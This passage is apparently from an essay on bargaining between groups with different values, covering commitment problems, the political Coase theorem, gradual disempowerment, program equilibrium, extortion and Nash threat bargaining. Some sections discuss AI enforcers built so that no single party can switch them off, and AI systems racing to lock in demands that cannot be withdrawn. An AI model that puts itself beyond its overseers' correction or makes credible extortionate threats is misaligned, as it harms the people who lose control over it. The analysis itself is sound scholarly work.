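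Groups might agree to such a rule beforehand, which would make the compulsion voluntary in a sense. Before people learn their own valuations in the 0.4 case, each can expect to gain 0.1 from a rule that everyone pays, so all have reason to accept it. But anyone who already knows that their value is 0.1 will refuse. B already knows how it feels about the stars, and groups with settled moral views usually know their valuations too. They are more likely to accept a general rule that covers many future decisions, since none of them can tell which ones it will lose. The rule would still have to bind a group that agreed to it and then lost.

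## Deals that cannot bind the parties

Suppose A agrees to keep the sky dark for a payment of 80, and B pays it all at once. A then has the money and could still gain another 60 by launching its satellites. If B pays only after A has given up its satellites for good, A risks B keeping the money. At least one of them needs to make a credible commitment, a promise or threat that others have reason to believe.

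Parties who deal with each other year after year can sometimes keep a deal without a court. If both have a yearly discount factor of 0.9, satellites worth 60 in total to A are worth 6 a year. A dark sky is worth 10 a year to B, so B can pay A 8 at the end of every dark year and still gain 2. If A launches, it gets 6 a year instead of 8. If B withholds a payment, it saves 8 but loses future gains of 2 a year, which are worth 18 to it at that point. Both do better by keeping the deal, as long as their positions stay about the same.

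### When one side is growing stronger

Deals become much harder to keep when one side expects to be stronger later. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly through war. War is puzzling because it destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, and they could avoid the damage by agreeing in advance on a division like the one they expect from the war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) discusses several reasons why rational states might fight anyway. One is hidden information, which also prevents some deals over satellites. Another is that states may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, even if they know everything about each other.

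Suppose two sides are dividing a benefit worth 1 each period, such as the value of deciding how the sky is used that year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole flow of benefits is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. Either side can start a conflict. Each side then loses 1, and the winner gets the entire flow from then on. One side is in decline, with an 80 per cent chance of winning now but only a 20 per cent chance from the next period onwards.

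If the declining side fights now, it can expect

0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

If it waits, the rising side will be able to get 7 by fighting in the next period, and won't accept less than that from then on. This leaves at most 3 for the declining side. Even if the rising side gives up the entire flow in the current period, the declining side gets only

1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7.

It therefore fights, although both sides would prefer a binding agreement to split the flow 80–20 in every period.

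| | Declining side | Rising side | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict now | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Most generous peace the rising side can credibly offer | 3.7 | 6.3 | 10 |
| Binding 80–20 split of the flow | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The rising side would sign the 80–20 split today, since 2 is better than 1. But one period later it could get 7 by fighting, so it would demand new terms. The declining side knows this, so the rising side's signature doesn't reassure it.

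Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it doesn't fear an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a war, but a stronger Russia would have had little reason to keep the promise, so it was hardly worth making. This fear may have made German leaders more willing to risk a war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

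Better information doesn't solve the commitment problem, and can even start the conflict sooner. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became less willing to make concessions to Hitler as it learned more about what he wanted. If hidden information had been the only obstacle, learning more should have helped the two sides agree on terms.

Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down if the amount one side can secure by force grows, in a single period, by more than the surplus from avoiding conflict. In the example, the rising side can get 1 by fighting now or 7 by fighting next period, which is worth 6.3 today. The increase of 5.3 exceeds the surplus of 2.

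Whether peace is possible therefore depends partly on the speed of the change. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning fell evenly from 80 to 20 per cent over nine periods instead of one. It could keep nearly the whole flow during the decline and afterwards 0.3 a period, which is less than a third of the flow. This would be worth about 7.3, slightly more than the 7 it could get by fighting at the start, so peace would be possible.

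Secure shares rule out a war for the other side's resources, but Powell's condition applies to any wasteful way of locking in an advantage. His examples include politicians who surround a policy with bureaucratic protections so that their opponents can't undo it. Similarly, a group that expects to lose influence over the sky might push through a permanent ban on all satellites, including some that both groups want to keep.

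One remedy is for the rising side to hand over some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon notes that in the European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. This remedy works better when shares are secure. If the flow is income from property, the rising side can transfer 80 per cent of the property today, and nobody can take it back later. Secure shares don't protect a promise about how A will treat the sky in twenty years.

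### Lotteries and casting votes

When B had only 50 to spend, it could still buy a two-thirds chance of a dark sky. But if B wins the draw, A has already received the 50 and would gain another 60 by launching, so it has a reason to ignore the result. Powell makes the same point about wars over things that nobody can divide. There is always some agreement that both sides prefer to fighting, such as a draw with the same odds as the war and none of its destruction, but the loser of the draw may fight anyway.

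A concession can also weaken the side that makes it. Suppose A and B share an eleven-seat council that licenses launches by majority vote, and B holds eight seats. B keeps its majority if it gives up one seat, but giving up three leaves it with five, and A can then license whatever it likes. B may therefore refuse to go below six seats, even for an offer that would otherwise be fair, because A could use its new majority to take much more.

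In a model by Fearon that Powell describes, the sides never fight if each small concession causes only a small change in power. A sudden jump in power can cause a fight, but Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large if conflict destroys a fixed fraction of what is at stake. If that fraction is a tenth, a fight is certain only if the jump raises one side's chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points. Groups could sometimes avoid such jumps by changing the rules, for example by requiring eight votes for irreversible decisions.

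Repeated dealing cannot enforce a deal if one breach removes the other side's ability to respond. Fearon compares two states to gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A gunslinger who has been killed cannot punish the betrayal. Secure shares protect the groups from this extreme. But B's threat to stop its yearly payments would do little to deter A if A's satellites became so profitable that it no longer needed the money.

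### Promises made by whoever holds power

A court could hold A to its promise, provided that A can't overrule the court. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu asks whether the Coase theorem carries over to politics. If it did, societies would adopt efficient policies no matter who ruled, because the people who gained from a policy could compensate those who lost. Acemoglu argues that it doesn't carry over, because no outside power enforces promises made by whoever controls the state.

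Suppose a ruler blocks a new industry that would make the country richer, because its owners might become powerful enough to remove the ruler. The citizens could offer the ruler a generous pension to step aside, but an ex-ruler could not make them pay it. If the ruler instead stays and promises not to seize the industry's profits, the citizens could not enforce that promise either. So the country stays poorer than it could be, even though everyone can see a better arrangement.

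The laboratory study *The Political Coase Theorem* gives this account some support. Groups got better results when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some players could commit and when committing required them to redistribute political power. Unlike real rulers, however, the players had an experimenter to enforce the rules.

Rulers can sometimes bind themselves by giving power away. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this idea to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote, even though they could expect higher taxes as a result. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. Income inequality in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, on a scale where 0 is complete equality.

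In one model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, perhaps because they are only occasionally well organised. The elite would pay them not to revolt, but has no reason to keep paying once the threat has passed.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose redistribution is worth 1 to the poor in each year that they receive it, with the same discount factor of 0.9. A threat arises each year with probability q, and the elite pays only in those years. In a year when the poor can revolt, the elite's promise to pay now and in future threatening years is worth

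1 + 0.9 × 10q = 1 + 9q.

Suppose a revolution would be worth 5 to the poor. They accept the promise when q is 0.6, because the promise is then worth 6.4, but reject it when q is 0.1, because it is then worth only 1.9. If everyone could vote, the poor majority would set taxes every year, which would be worth 10 to them. The elite prefers this to losing everything in a revolution, so it extends the vote.

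Acemoglu and Robinson's argument implies that a strong and permanent labour movement gives the elite less need to concede the vote, since the elite knows it will have to keep paying. They suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

Other explanations for wider suffrage are that elites came to believe in it, that competing elite factions wanted new voters, or that the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but they think the threat of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to poorer people in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper's formal result about when the elite chooses each concession, so the exact dividing line in the original paper is not reliable.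 *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on that correction.

A more basic limitation is that the model assumes nobody can take the vote away again. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that it is hard to exclude people once they have voting rights and political parties. But they also know that coups happen, and in *A Theory of Political Transitions* they emphasise that the rich still have an incentive to oppose democracy. Giving people the vote therefore binds an elite only while it is hard to reverse.

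### Groups whose labour loses its value

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is also a shift in power. Workers with secure shares would keep their property but could no longer influence shared outcomes by threatening to strike.

In the simplified franchise model, full replacement of labour would reduce q to zero if the workers' only threat was to stop working. A promise to keep consulting or paying them would then be worth only what they received in the first year. The owners of AI might intend to keep the promise, but they or their successors could change their minds, and the workers would have no way to hold them to it.

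The workers therefore have a reason to use their influence while they still have it. They might try to block automation altogether, even though both sides could gain from automating and sharing the proceeds. The declining side in Powell's model faced the same problem. As in that model, a slower transition would help, because the workers could receive more of the benefits before their position weakened.

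They could also ask for property instead of promises. If shares are secure, owning part of the AI industry would give them an income even after nobody needed their labour, and they could use it to bid for shared outcomes. This is probably their best protection under the assumptions. But they would have to pay for outcomes where they could once say no, which is a much weaker position if others want the outcome more.

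Political rights would avoid that problem if they lasted. In the nineteenth century, an elite that tried to take back the vote risked strikes and revolts. If AI systems did most of the work and staffed the police and army, that risk might be much smaller. Workers would then need some other way to protect the right to vote, and they would have more power to demand one before AI took over those jobs than afterward.

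Existing contract law may do little to bind the parties. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* considers agreements to divide the wealth that might come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Common-law courts typically don't enforce contracts over future income, and agreements about future influence have an unclear legal status. Some deals would therefore have to rely on private arbitration and enforcement by AI. The essay argues that people have to make these deals early or not at all.

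### An enforcer that both sides build

Perhaps AI could supply the missing enforcement. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in the Forethought essay on trade between moral views, suggest that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, so that groups could trade without trusting each other. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* likewise treats institutions enforced by AGI as something that could shape the future for a very long time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* asks whether AI systems could commit themselves even if no law stood above them. If they could do this much better than people, they might avoid some common failures of human diplomacy. (They could also make threats more credible.)

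A loyal AI doesn't make its owner's promises binding by default. If A's AI delegate always does what A currently wants, it will help A break the contract as soon as A wants to. To bind A, the AI has to follow the instructions A gave when signing, even if A later objects. A therefore has to give up some control over the AI to be trusted.

A and B could instead build an enforcer together and give it control of the launch sites. For this to work, each side would need a way to check that the enforcer had no hidden loyalty to the other, and neither side could have the power to retrain, replace or switch it off alone. The enforcer would also have to interpret the contract sensibly in unforeseen situations, such as the invention of a satellite that is invisible from the ground.

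Such an enforcer would solve the problem Acemoglu describes, because it would have authority over the parties. But it would also hold the power they were afraid to give each other. The parties could keep a joint right to switch it off, which would let them correct mistakes, but only when both agreed there was one. Without that right, they might have to live with a badly written contract for as long as the enforcer lasted, and so might people who had never agreed to it.

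### Programs that read each other

A different approach needs no third party, at least in theory. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. This would help the Democrat and the Republican in Pelc's model. Each gets 100 if both fund parks and 0 if neither does, but either can get 150 by cheating while the other funds parks.

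Each of them could submit a program that funds parks if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise funds its submitter's party. If both submit this program, both fund parks. If the Democrat submits anything else, the Republican's program funds the Republican party, and the Democrat can't get more than 0. Neither can gain by switching, even though they play only once and no court is involved.

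Comparing the text is a fragile method, because two programs that differ by a single space would fail to cooperate. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Two of these programs will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. A proof of it would make both cooperate, and the programs can prove that this is so. They can therefore prove that both cooperate, which makes them cooperate.

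In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that doesn't need proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. At each step there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulated program cooperates outright, which ends the chain, and all the earlier programs then copy that move. A program that always cheats can exploit this one only 5 per cent of the time.

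These results leave part of the bargaining problem unsolved. Tennenholtz's method can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself, including very unequal outcomes and some wasteful ones. The players therefore still have to agree on which programs to submit.

The method also works only if each side knows that the program it reads is the one that will act, and that the owner can't replace or override it afterwards. A could show B a cooperative program and then launch from a site that the program doesn't control. The behaviour of modern AI systems depends on billions of learned numbers, so it is hard to prove what a system will do even with a complete copy of it. The method fits digital actions that happen all at once, such as transferring money, much better than a promise to keep the sky dark for a century.

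### Deposits, audits and the state

Krier relies on more familiar institutions. AI agents could hold deposits in escrow, record who honours their agreements, and check compliance almost instantly. If A would forfeit a deposit of 70 by launching, it has no reason to break the deal for a gain of 60.

Better auditing reduces the size of such deposits. Suppose a party could gain 60 from a hidden breach, and an audit would catch it half the time. The deposit must then be more than 120 to deter the breach. If the audit would catch it nine times in ten, a deposit of about 67 is enough. A group with few resources might be able to afford only the smaller deposit, so better auditing could determine whether it can make a believable promise at all.

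Krier recognises that the political Coase theorem raises a harder problem, since a government can break its own promises. He replies that transparent bargaining would make theft and bribery more visible, and so more politically damaging. He also wants automated audits of public spending, systems that detect corruption, and real-time monitoring of whether private interests have captured regulators.

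These measures would help where voters, courts or rival politicians can punish what an audit reveals. They would do less against a government that no longer depended on its citizens. People might know exactly which promise it had broken, and when, but be unable to do anything about it. Krier calls the state's role in enforcing contracts non-negotiable. His system therefore depends on a state that is strong enough to enforce other people's promises but can still be made to keep its own.

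| Way of binding a promise | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated payments | Both sides keep needing the deal | The parties, by ending the deal |
| Transfer of property | Secure shares | Whoever protects property |
| Votes or vetoes | High costs of taking them back | Voters, courts or people who can resist |
| Jointly built AI enforcer | Both sides can inspect it, and neither can control it alone | The enforcer |
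| Programs that read each other | The visible program really acts, and its owner can't override it | The programs, within what they control |
| Deposits and automated audits | Reliable detection and a neutral holder of the deposit | The holder of the deposit, backed by a court |

### The AI developers' own pledges

AI companies also had a commitment problem in 2026. Each may want to move more slowly for safety reasons, but a company that slows down alone can lose ground to its competitors. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February, it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Because the pledge was unilateral, Anthropic could change it without anyone else's agreement.

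In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow development and committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) by the news agency ANI. The evaluators could make it easier to see whether a company is keeping its promises. But detecting a breach doesn't stop it, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also remove them.

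Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), but it is voluntary and courts can't enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026).

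Matching pledges can still have some force, as B's yearly payments do. If OpenAI sent its evaluators away, Anthropic might do so too, and both companies could lose the trust of the public and the government. The pledges work best while the companies are roughly level. A company that expected to pull far ahead within a few months would have much more to gain from leaving, and its rivals would have less time to respond.

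## Unequal threat points and extortion

An agreement that both sides keep can still be a poor deal for the side that would have lost more without one. Suppose two groups each hold 50 units of resources, one in the hills and one on a low coast. The sea will rise unless both groups act to stop it, which would take almost none of their resources. If they fail to agree, the hill group will be left with resources worth 45 and the coast group with resources worth only 5. If they agree, they keep the full 100 between them.

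The two groups gain 50 in total by agreeing. Under Nash's solution, each group gets half of that gain on top of its threat point, so the hill group ends up with 70 and the coast group with 30. The coast group has given up 20 of its original 50 to prevent a flood that neither group wanted.

The coast group's share was secure against theft, but most of its value depended on the sea level, which was a shared outcome. Nobody stole from the group, and it would still have held title to the land after the flood.

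If groups value resources at a steady rate and can pay each other freely, Nash's solution gives each group

½ × (total to divide + its own threat point − the other's threat point).

For the coast group this is ½ × (100 + 5 − 45) = 30. An exposed group therefore has reason to spend on protection that it never expects to use. Suppose the coast group pays 8 for a sea wall, which leaves it with 42, and the wall would preserve 35 of that if the talks failed. The groups now have 92 to divide, and the coast group gets ½ × (92 + 35 − 45) = 41, which is 11 more than it would get without the wall, even after paying for it. The 8 is still wasted, because the groups agree and the sea never rises.

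### Losing leverage without losing property

Gradual disempowerment can worsen a group's threat point while its property stays the same. Suppose industry owners and workers each hold 50 units of property and disagree about shared outcomes such as pollution and public safety. As long as factories need workers and the army needs soldiers, the workers can strike or refuse to serve. Both sides would then do badly, with payoffs of perhaps 20 each, so they settle on equal terms. If AI takes over the work and the fighting, the owners can carry on without the workers and decide the shared outcomes as they like.

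| | Property (owners, workers) | Without agreement | With agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and the army need people | 50, 50 | 20, 20 | 50, 50 |
| AI does the work and the fighting | 50, 50 | 45, 5 | 70, 30 |

The numbers are illustrative. Ownership is the same in both rows, but the workers have lost 20 because their refusal to cooperate no longer harms the owners much.

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the result of any bargain depends heavily on what happens without an agreement, which can change over time. They add that timing also matters because people who are still short of basic goods might get most of what they want from a bargain struck today. Once they are very rich and their values are closer to linear, a modest concession will no longer satisfy them.

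### Threats that a party chooses

Nobody planned the rising sea. But under the formula, the hill group gains as much from lowering the coast group's threat point by 10 as from raising its own by 10, so it would benefit from making the flood worse.

Nash took up this problem in a 1953 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, which extended his earlier theory to negotiations that involve threats. Both parties first commit to what they will do if the talks fail, and then both state their demands. They get what they asked for if the demands are compatible, and otherwise they carry out their threats.

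In a variant of the night-sky case, A has no use for satellites, and filling the sky would leave A worse off by 10 and still harm B by 100. A would normally leave the sky dark. But if A can commit to filling the sky unless B pays, the threat point becomes −10 for A and −100 for B. Relative to that point, a payment of p gives A a gain of p + 10 and B a gain of 100 − p. These gains are equal when p is 45, so B pays 45 for the dark sky it would otherwise have had for free.

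| What A commits to if talks fail | A without a deal | B without a deal | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filling the sky | −10 | −100 | 45 |
| Filling it with flashing lights | −20 | −200 | 90 |

The payment is half the difference between the harm to B and the harm to A, so A has an incentive to find acts that harm B a lot and itself little. B has the same incentive. If B could commit to an act that harms itself by 10 and A by 60, the threat points would be −70 for A and −110 for B, and B's payment would fall from 45 to 20. Neither side carries out its threat once they agree, but both have reason to keep inventing worse ones. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* extends the idea to many players, with every set of players choosing a joint threat.

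Nash's result depends on A being committed to its threat. If B refuses to pay, A would rather keep its 10 than fill the sky, and B may know this. In *Commitments to threat strategies in Nash bargaining*, Mao (1993) lets the players decide whether to commit. With two players, there is an equilibrium in which both commit and reach the Nash solution, but one three-player example has no such equilibrium. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Houba and Bolt (1997) modelled the talks as a series of offers, including a version without commitment, and got different results from the standard models. They recovered the standard results only by adding assumptions that the standard analysis makes implicitly.

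Announcing such a threat isn't enough to make it believable. As Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment*, nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes they threaten sincerely and then change their minds. But people have found ways to make these threats credible. For example, a plaintiff who brings a meritless lawsuit in the hope of a settlement can make the threat of a trial credible by paying some of the costs early (Rasmusen 2005, *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*).

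A could do something similar. Suppose filling the sky costs 14 and brings in 4 from advertising, for the same net loss of 10. If A spends 12 of the 14 on rockets before the talks begin, finishing the job costs only 2 more and earns 4, so A would launch if B refused. B then pays 51 under Nash's solution, and A is 39 better off after the cost of the rockets.

Threats are also easier to believe between parties who will meet again, because A may accept a loss of 10 today to be taken seriously next year. Abreu and Pearce found in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's one-off negotiation. Groups that share a planet deal with each other repeatedly, and this repetition, which helped A and B keep their promises, can also help A extort B.

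### Telling extortion from trade

Extortion means obtaining a concession by committing to a harmful act that one would otherwise have no reason to carry out. When satellites were worth 60 to A, B's payment was trade because A gave up something it wanted in return. When launching them costs A 10, B is paying only to remove the threat.

If the extortion works, the sky stays dark and no resources go to waste, so the outcome is efficient. White, in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, asks what is wrong in a case like this. In White's example, Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or be sorry, and Brown stays out. It would be wrong for Green to carry out the threat, but Green hasn't done so and won't have to. Most people still think Green has wronged Brown. In the night-sky case, at least part of the objection is that B has lost 45 and got nothing it wouldn't have had if A had minded its own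 business.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest another way to recognise a threat, by comparing the outcome with a world in which the person making the threat had never existed. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he pays. This test has some appeal, but it would also count A as making a threat when satellites are worth 60 to A, because B would be better off if A had never existed.

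| Case | Would the party do it if it could gain no concession? | Would the other side be better off without that party? |
|---|---|---|
| A gives up satellites worth 60 to it for a payment of 80 | Yes | Yes |
| A gives up satellites that would cost it 10 for a payment of 45 | No | Yes |
| Workers strike for higher pay | No | No |
| B threatens to shoot down A's profitable satellites, at a loss to itself | No | Yes |

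Strikes are a hard case for the definition. Workers who prefer their wages to idleness would stop work only to gain something by it, and the strike harms their employer. By the first test alone, they are extortionists. One answer is that the employer was never entitled to their work, so withholding it takes away a benefit rather than doing harm. The employer is also better off with the workers than without them, even at the higher wage.

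B's threat to shoot down satellites is an even harder case, because the two tests give the same answers for it as for A's extortion. Most people would call the threat self-defence if B has a right to a dark sky, but if A has a right to launch, B is the extortionist. Choosing between these descriptions requires a prior view about who holds which right, which the two tests don't provide.

Whether an act harms someone therefore depends on the baseline, the no-deal situation with which one compares it. The baseline could be whatever came before the dispute, whatever the law entitles each side to, or whatever each side would do if bargaining were impossible. These can all differ. If A has been launching satellites for years, the past favours A, while a new law might favour B. (Agreement among philosophers seems unlikely to come soon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they gave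 the nature of coercion little sustained attention before the 1970s.)

For dealings between groups with different values, the last baseline is probably the most useful, because it doesn't require the groups to agree about rights. But it has to be applied to the whole plan. Once A has spent 12 on rockets, it has a real reason to launch, so a test applied only on launch day would classify B's payment of 51 as trade, even though A would never have bought the rockets if it hadn't expected B to pay.

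### One per cent against ninety-nine

Christiano's example of value-sensitive bargaining is a group with 1 per cent of the world's resources that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half.

Without the threat, the minority has 1 and the majority 99. If the minority can commit to destroying everything, both have 0 without a deal. The surplus is then the whole 100, and Nash's solution gives each side 50. The minority gains 49 by making the threat and would lose 1 by carrying it out.

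The majority could build the same device and announce the same threat, but it would gain nothing, because the threat point is already 0 for both sides and a second device can't lower it. If only the majority had a device, it would lose 99 by using it to deprive the minority of 1, so the minority would have little reason to believe the threat and the majority would have little to gain from making it. The minority's advantage comes from having less to lose. Taylor's fixed-total games exclude this problem because nobody in them can make everyone worse off at once.

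One odd response would be for the majority to split into 99 groups, each with its own doomsday device. There would then be 100 equal parties, and an equal division would give the original minority 1 again. But the minority could split up too, and there would already be at least 100 doomsday devices in the world.

Secure shares are supposed to rule out destroying the world, since that also destroys everybody's resources, but a smaller threat works in much the same way. In the night-sky case, A needs only 10 units to threaten B with a loss of 100. If A and B own 1,000 units between them, those 10 are 1 per cent of all resources. If A threatens to do something B finds morally wrong, A may not even need to leave its own property. For example, Alice can mistreat her own animals on her own land, and her secure share protects her from anyone who wants to stop her.

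### Which moral views lose most

Threats do the most damage when someone carries them out, and this damage is far worse according to some moral views than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which a small but meaningful fraction of all resources goes toward carrying out threats.

Suppose 2 per cent of resources goes into things that are bad on a given view and the other 98 per cent into things that are good. If a unit of bad things counts as heavily as a unit of good things, the future is worth 98 − 2 = 96 out of a possible 100. If bad things count ten times as much, it is worth 78. If they count fifty times as much, it is worth −2, which is worse than an empty universe. Bad things could count for more because the view gives more weight to suffering than to happiness, or because terrible things turn out to take fewer resources to make than wonderful ones.

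Whether a view sets a limit on how good the world can be also matters. Some views subtract the bad from the good and then apply the limit. If these views don't give bad things much extra weight, Moorhouse and MacAskill think the future is likely to be nearly as good as it can be by their standards, because 98 − 2 is still far more than is needed to reach the limit. Other views apply the limit to good things alone and count bad things separately. A large civilisation then reaches the limit on good things early, while the bad things go on adding up. The future is worth zero at most if bad things have a limit of at least the same size, and it is probably worse than nothing if they have no limit.

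Views that place no upper limit on value were already unlikely to gain much from trade, and threats that are carried out make their prospects worse if those views give heavy weight to bad things.

People can also lose a great deal to threats that nobody carries out. Moorhouse and MacAskill think those who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. They admit they haven't studied threats in depth. Little has been published on the subject, partly because people worry that spreading the research would make threats more common.

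### Racing to commit

A party that commits first can leave the other to choose between giving in and disaster. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel cannot swerve, which is an advantage if the other driver notices in time to swerve instead.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version in which two AI systems contest a resource. Each can build a successor that will demand 60 per cent no matter what, but the other needs time to verify this. Both may therefore lock in their demands before either learns what the other has done. The demands add up to 120 per cent, and neither successor can back down.

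Suppose each side would get 50 if neither committed and nothing if both did, while if only one committed, it would get 60 and the other 40. A side does better by committing if the other is less than 20 per cent likely to commit. If each commits with exactly that probability, both do so 4 per cent of the time, and each can expect 48 instead of 50. The loss is modest because a side gains only 10 by being the only one to commit. If it instead got 90 and left the other with 10, each would commit with a probability of 80 per cent, and both would do so in 64 per cent of cases.

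An AI that demands 60 per cent, but is known to retreat if the other's demand is incompatible, gives the other a reason to demand more. So although being able to retreat might seem safer, each AI may conclude that it is better off with a demand it can't withdraw.

It is unclear whether faster and more capable AI would help. It could reduce collisions by shortening the time needed to verify a commitment, but it could also make irreversible commitments more attractive by making them easier to prove.

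### Refusing to pay

If A knew that B would never give in, it would gain nothing by threatening to spend 10 on satellites. B doesn't have to be perfectly firm. If B pays with probability r and A carries out its threat whenever B refuses, A can expect

45r − 10(1 − r) = 55r − 10,

which is negative if r is below about 18 per cent. A reputation for refusing at least five times in six would be enough to deter A.

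But the reputation helps only if A knows about it before committing. If A has already handed the launch to a machine that it can't stop, B loses 100 if it refuses and 45 if it pays. B's firmness is itself a commitment, so B may end up in another race, this time to show first that it can't give in.

A rule of refusing every demand would also make B miss some good deals. When satellites are worth 60 to A, B gains 20 by paying 80, and it would forgo that gain if it treated A as an extortionist. B therefore needs to know what launching is worth to A, but an A that would lose 10 by launching has an incentive to claim that it would gain 60. Hidden valuations, which earlier made honest trade harder, also make extortion harder to detect.

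### Forbidding threats

A law could forbid extortion, but a court would then have to decide whether A would have launched anyway, which B couldn't determine either. Banning harmful acts isn't enough, because many threats are to do something lawful. People can even use the courts to extort others, by filing meritless lawsuits.

The law could instead require B's consent for any launch. A could then no longer threaten the sky, and nobody would have to examine A's motives. But B may care about many things besides the sky, and a law that gave everyone a veto over whatever upset them would bring back the holdouts. It would also let B's neighbours veto much of what B does with its own share.

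Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt whether all groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether it would be stable if they did. A group that expects to gain 45 from threats would lose that by accepting the law, and might ask for 45 in return for agreeing. Compensating the group would mean giving in to its threats in advance. As with majority voting, groups would find it easier to agree before they knew who would lose.

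### Changing how the parties bargain

Under Nash's formula, A gained by making a threat, so the parties could try a different rule. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, an essay by Diffractor, examines one such rule for dividing gains among any number of players. With two players, this rule has the same weakness as Nash's. If one player gains the power to do something that they don't care about but the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, they can demand $500 for not doing it.

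Diffractor traces the problem to the plausible assumption that having more options should never leave a player with less. The driver without a steering wheel is a counterexample, because if a mechanic fitted one, other drivers would expect this driver to swerve some of the time. Similarly, B might pay a lot to appease a machine that was bound to fill the sky through nobody's fault, but that is no reason to pay A, which can leave the sky alone.

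The essay proposes counting only the fallbacks that each side would choose if the talks failed, given what the other side would do, and then dividing the surplus equally. If satellites are worth 60 to A, A would launch without a deal, so B still pays 80. But B pays nothing if launching costs A 10, because A would then do nothing without a deal.

This rule gives the right answer in both night-sky cases, but Diffractor presents it as a partial fix with serious gaps. Often more than one fallback qualifies. Suppose two groups have 60 to divide, and there are two stable ways for them to live without a deal. One is worth 30 to the first group and 10 to the second, and the other is worth 10 to the first and 30 to the second. The deal gives the first group 40 under one fallback and 20 under the other, and the rule doesn't determine which to use. With more than two groups, it is also unclear whether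 to assume that the others would act together or separately if negotiations broke down.

A commenter under the essay also objected that the rule would reward agents for changing their preferences before they bargain. If A came to enjoy the look of satellites, filling the sky would become its honest fallback. The commenter also thought that an agent free to choose its policy in advance should choose to carry out its threats, since that policy benefits it. On that view, the other side can't dismiss the threat as hypothetical. The commenter suggested using what actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the fallback, but the parties can't observe this if they always reach agreement.

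A would also have to accept the new rule, and an A with a believable threat earns 45 under the old one.

### Safe Pareto improvements

If the parties can't agree on a fair rule, they may still be able to make failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has a research agenda on it. The agenda mentions single combat as a historical precedent, since two armies that accept the result of a duel avoid a battle.

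One kind of safe Pareto improvement uses a surrogate goal. B could build an AI delegate that dislikes some harmless thing, such as a giant billboard on the far side of the Moon, slightly more than it dislikes satellites. B itself doesn't care about the billboard, which nobody on Earth can see. If A would lose 9 instead of 10 by putting it up, A will prefer to threaten B's delegate with the billboard.

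Suppose the delegate gives in nine times out of ten, as it would have done if A had threatened the sky. A receives as much as before. In the tenth case, the delegate refuses and A carries out its threat. B would have lost 100, but now it loses nothing it cares about. A also saves 1, so both are better off.

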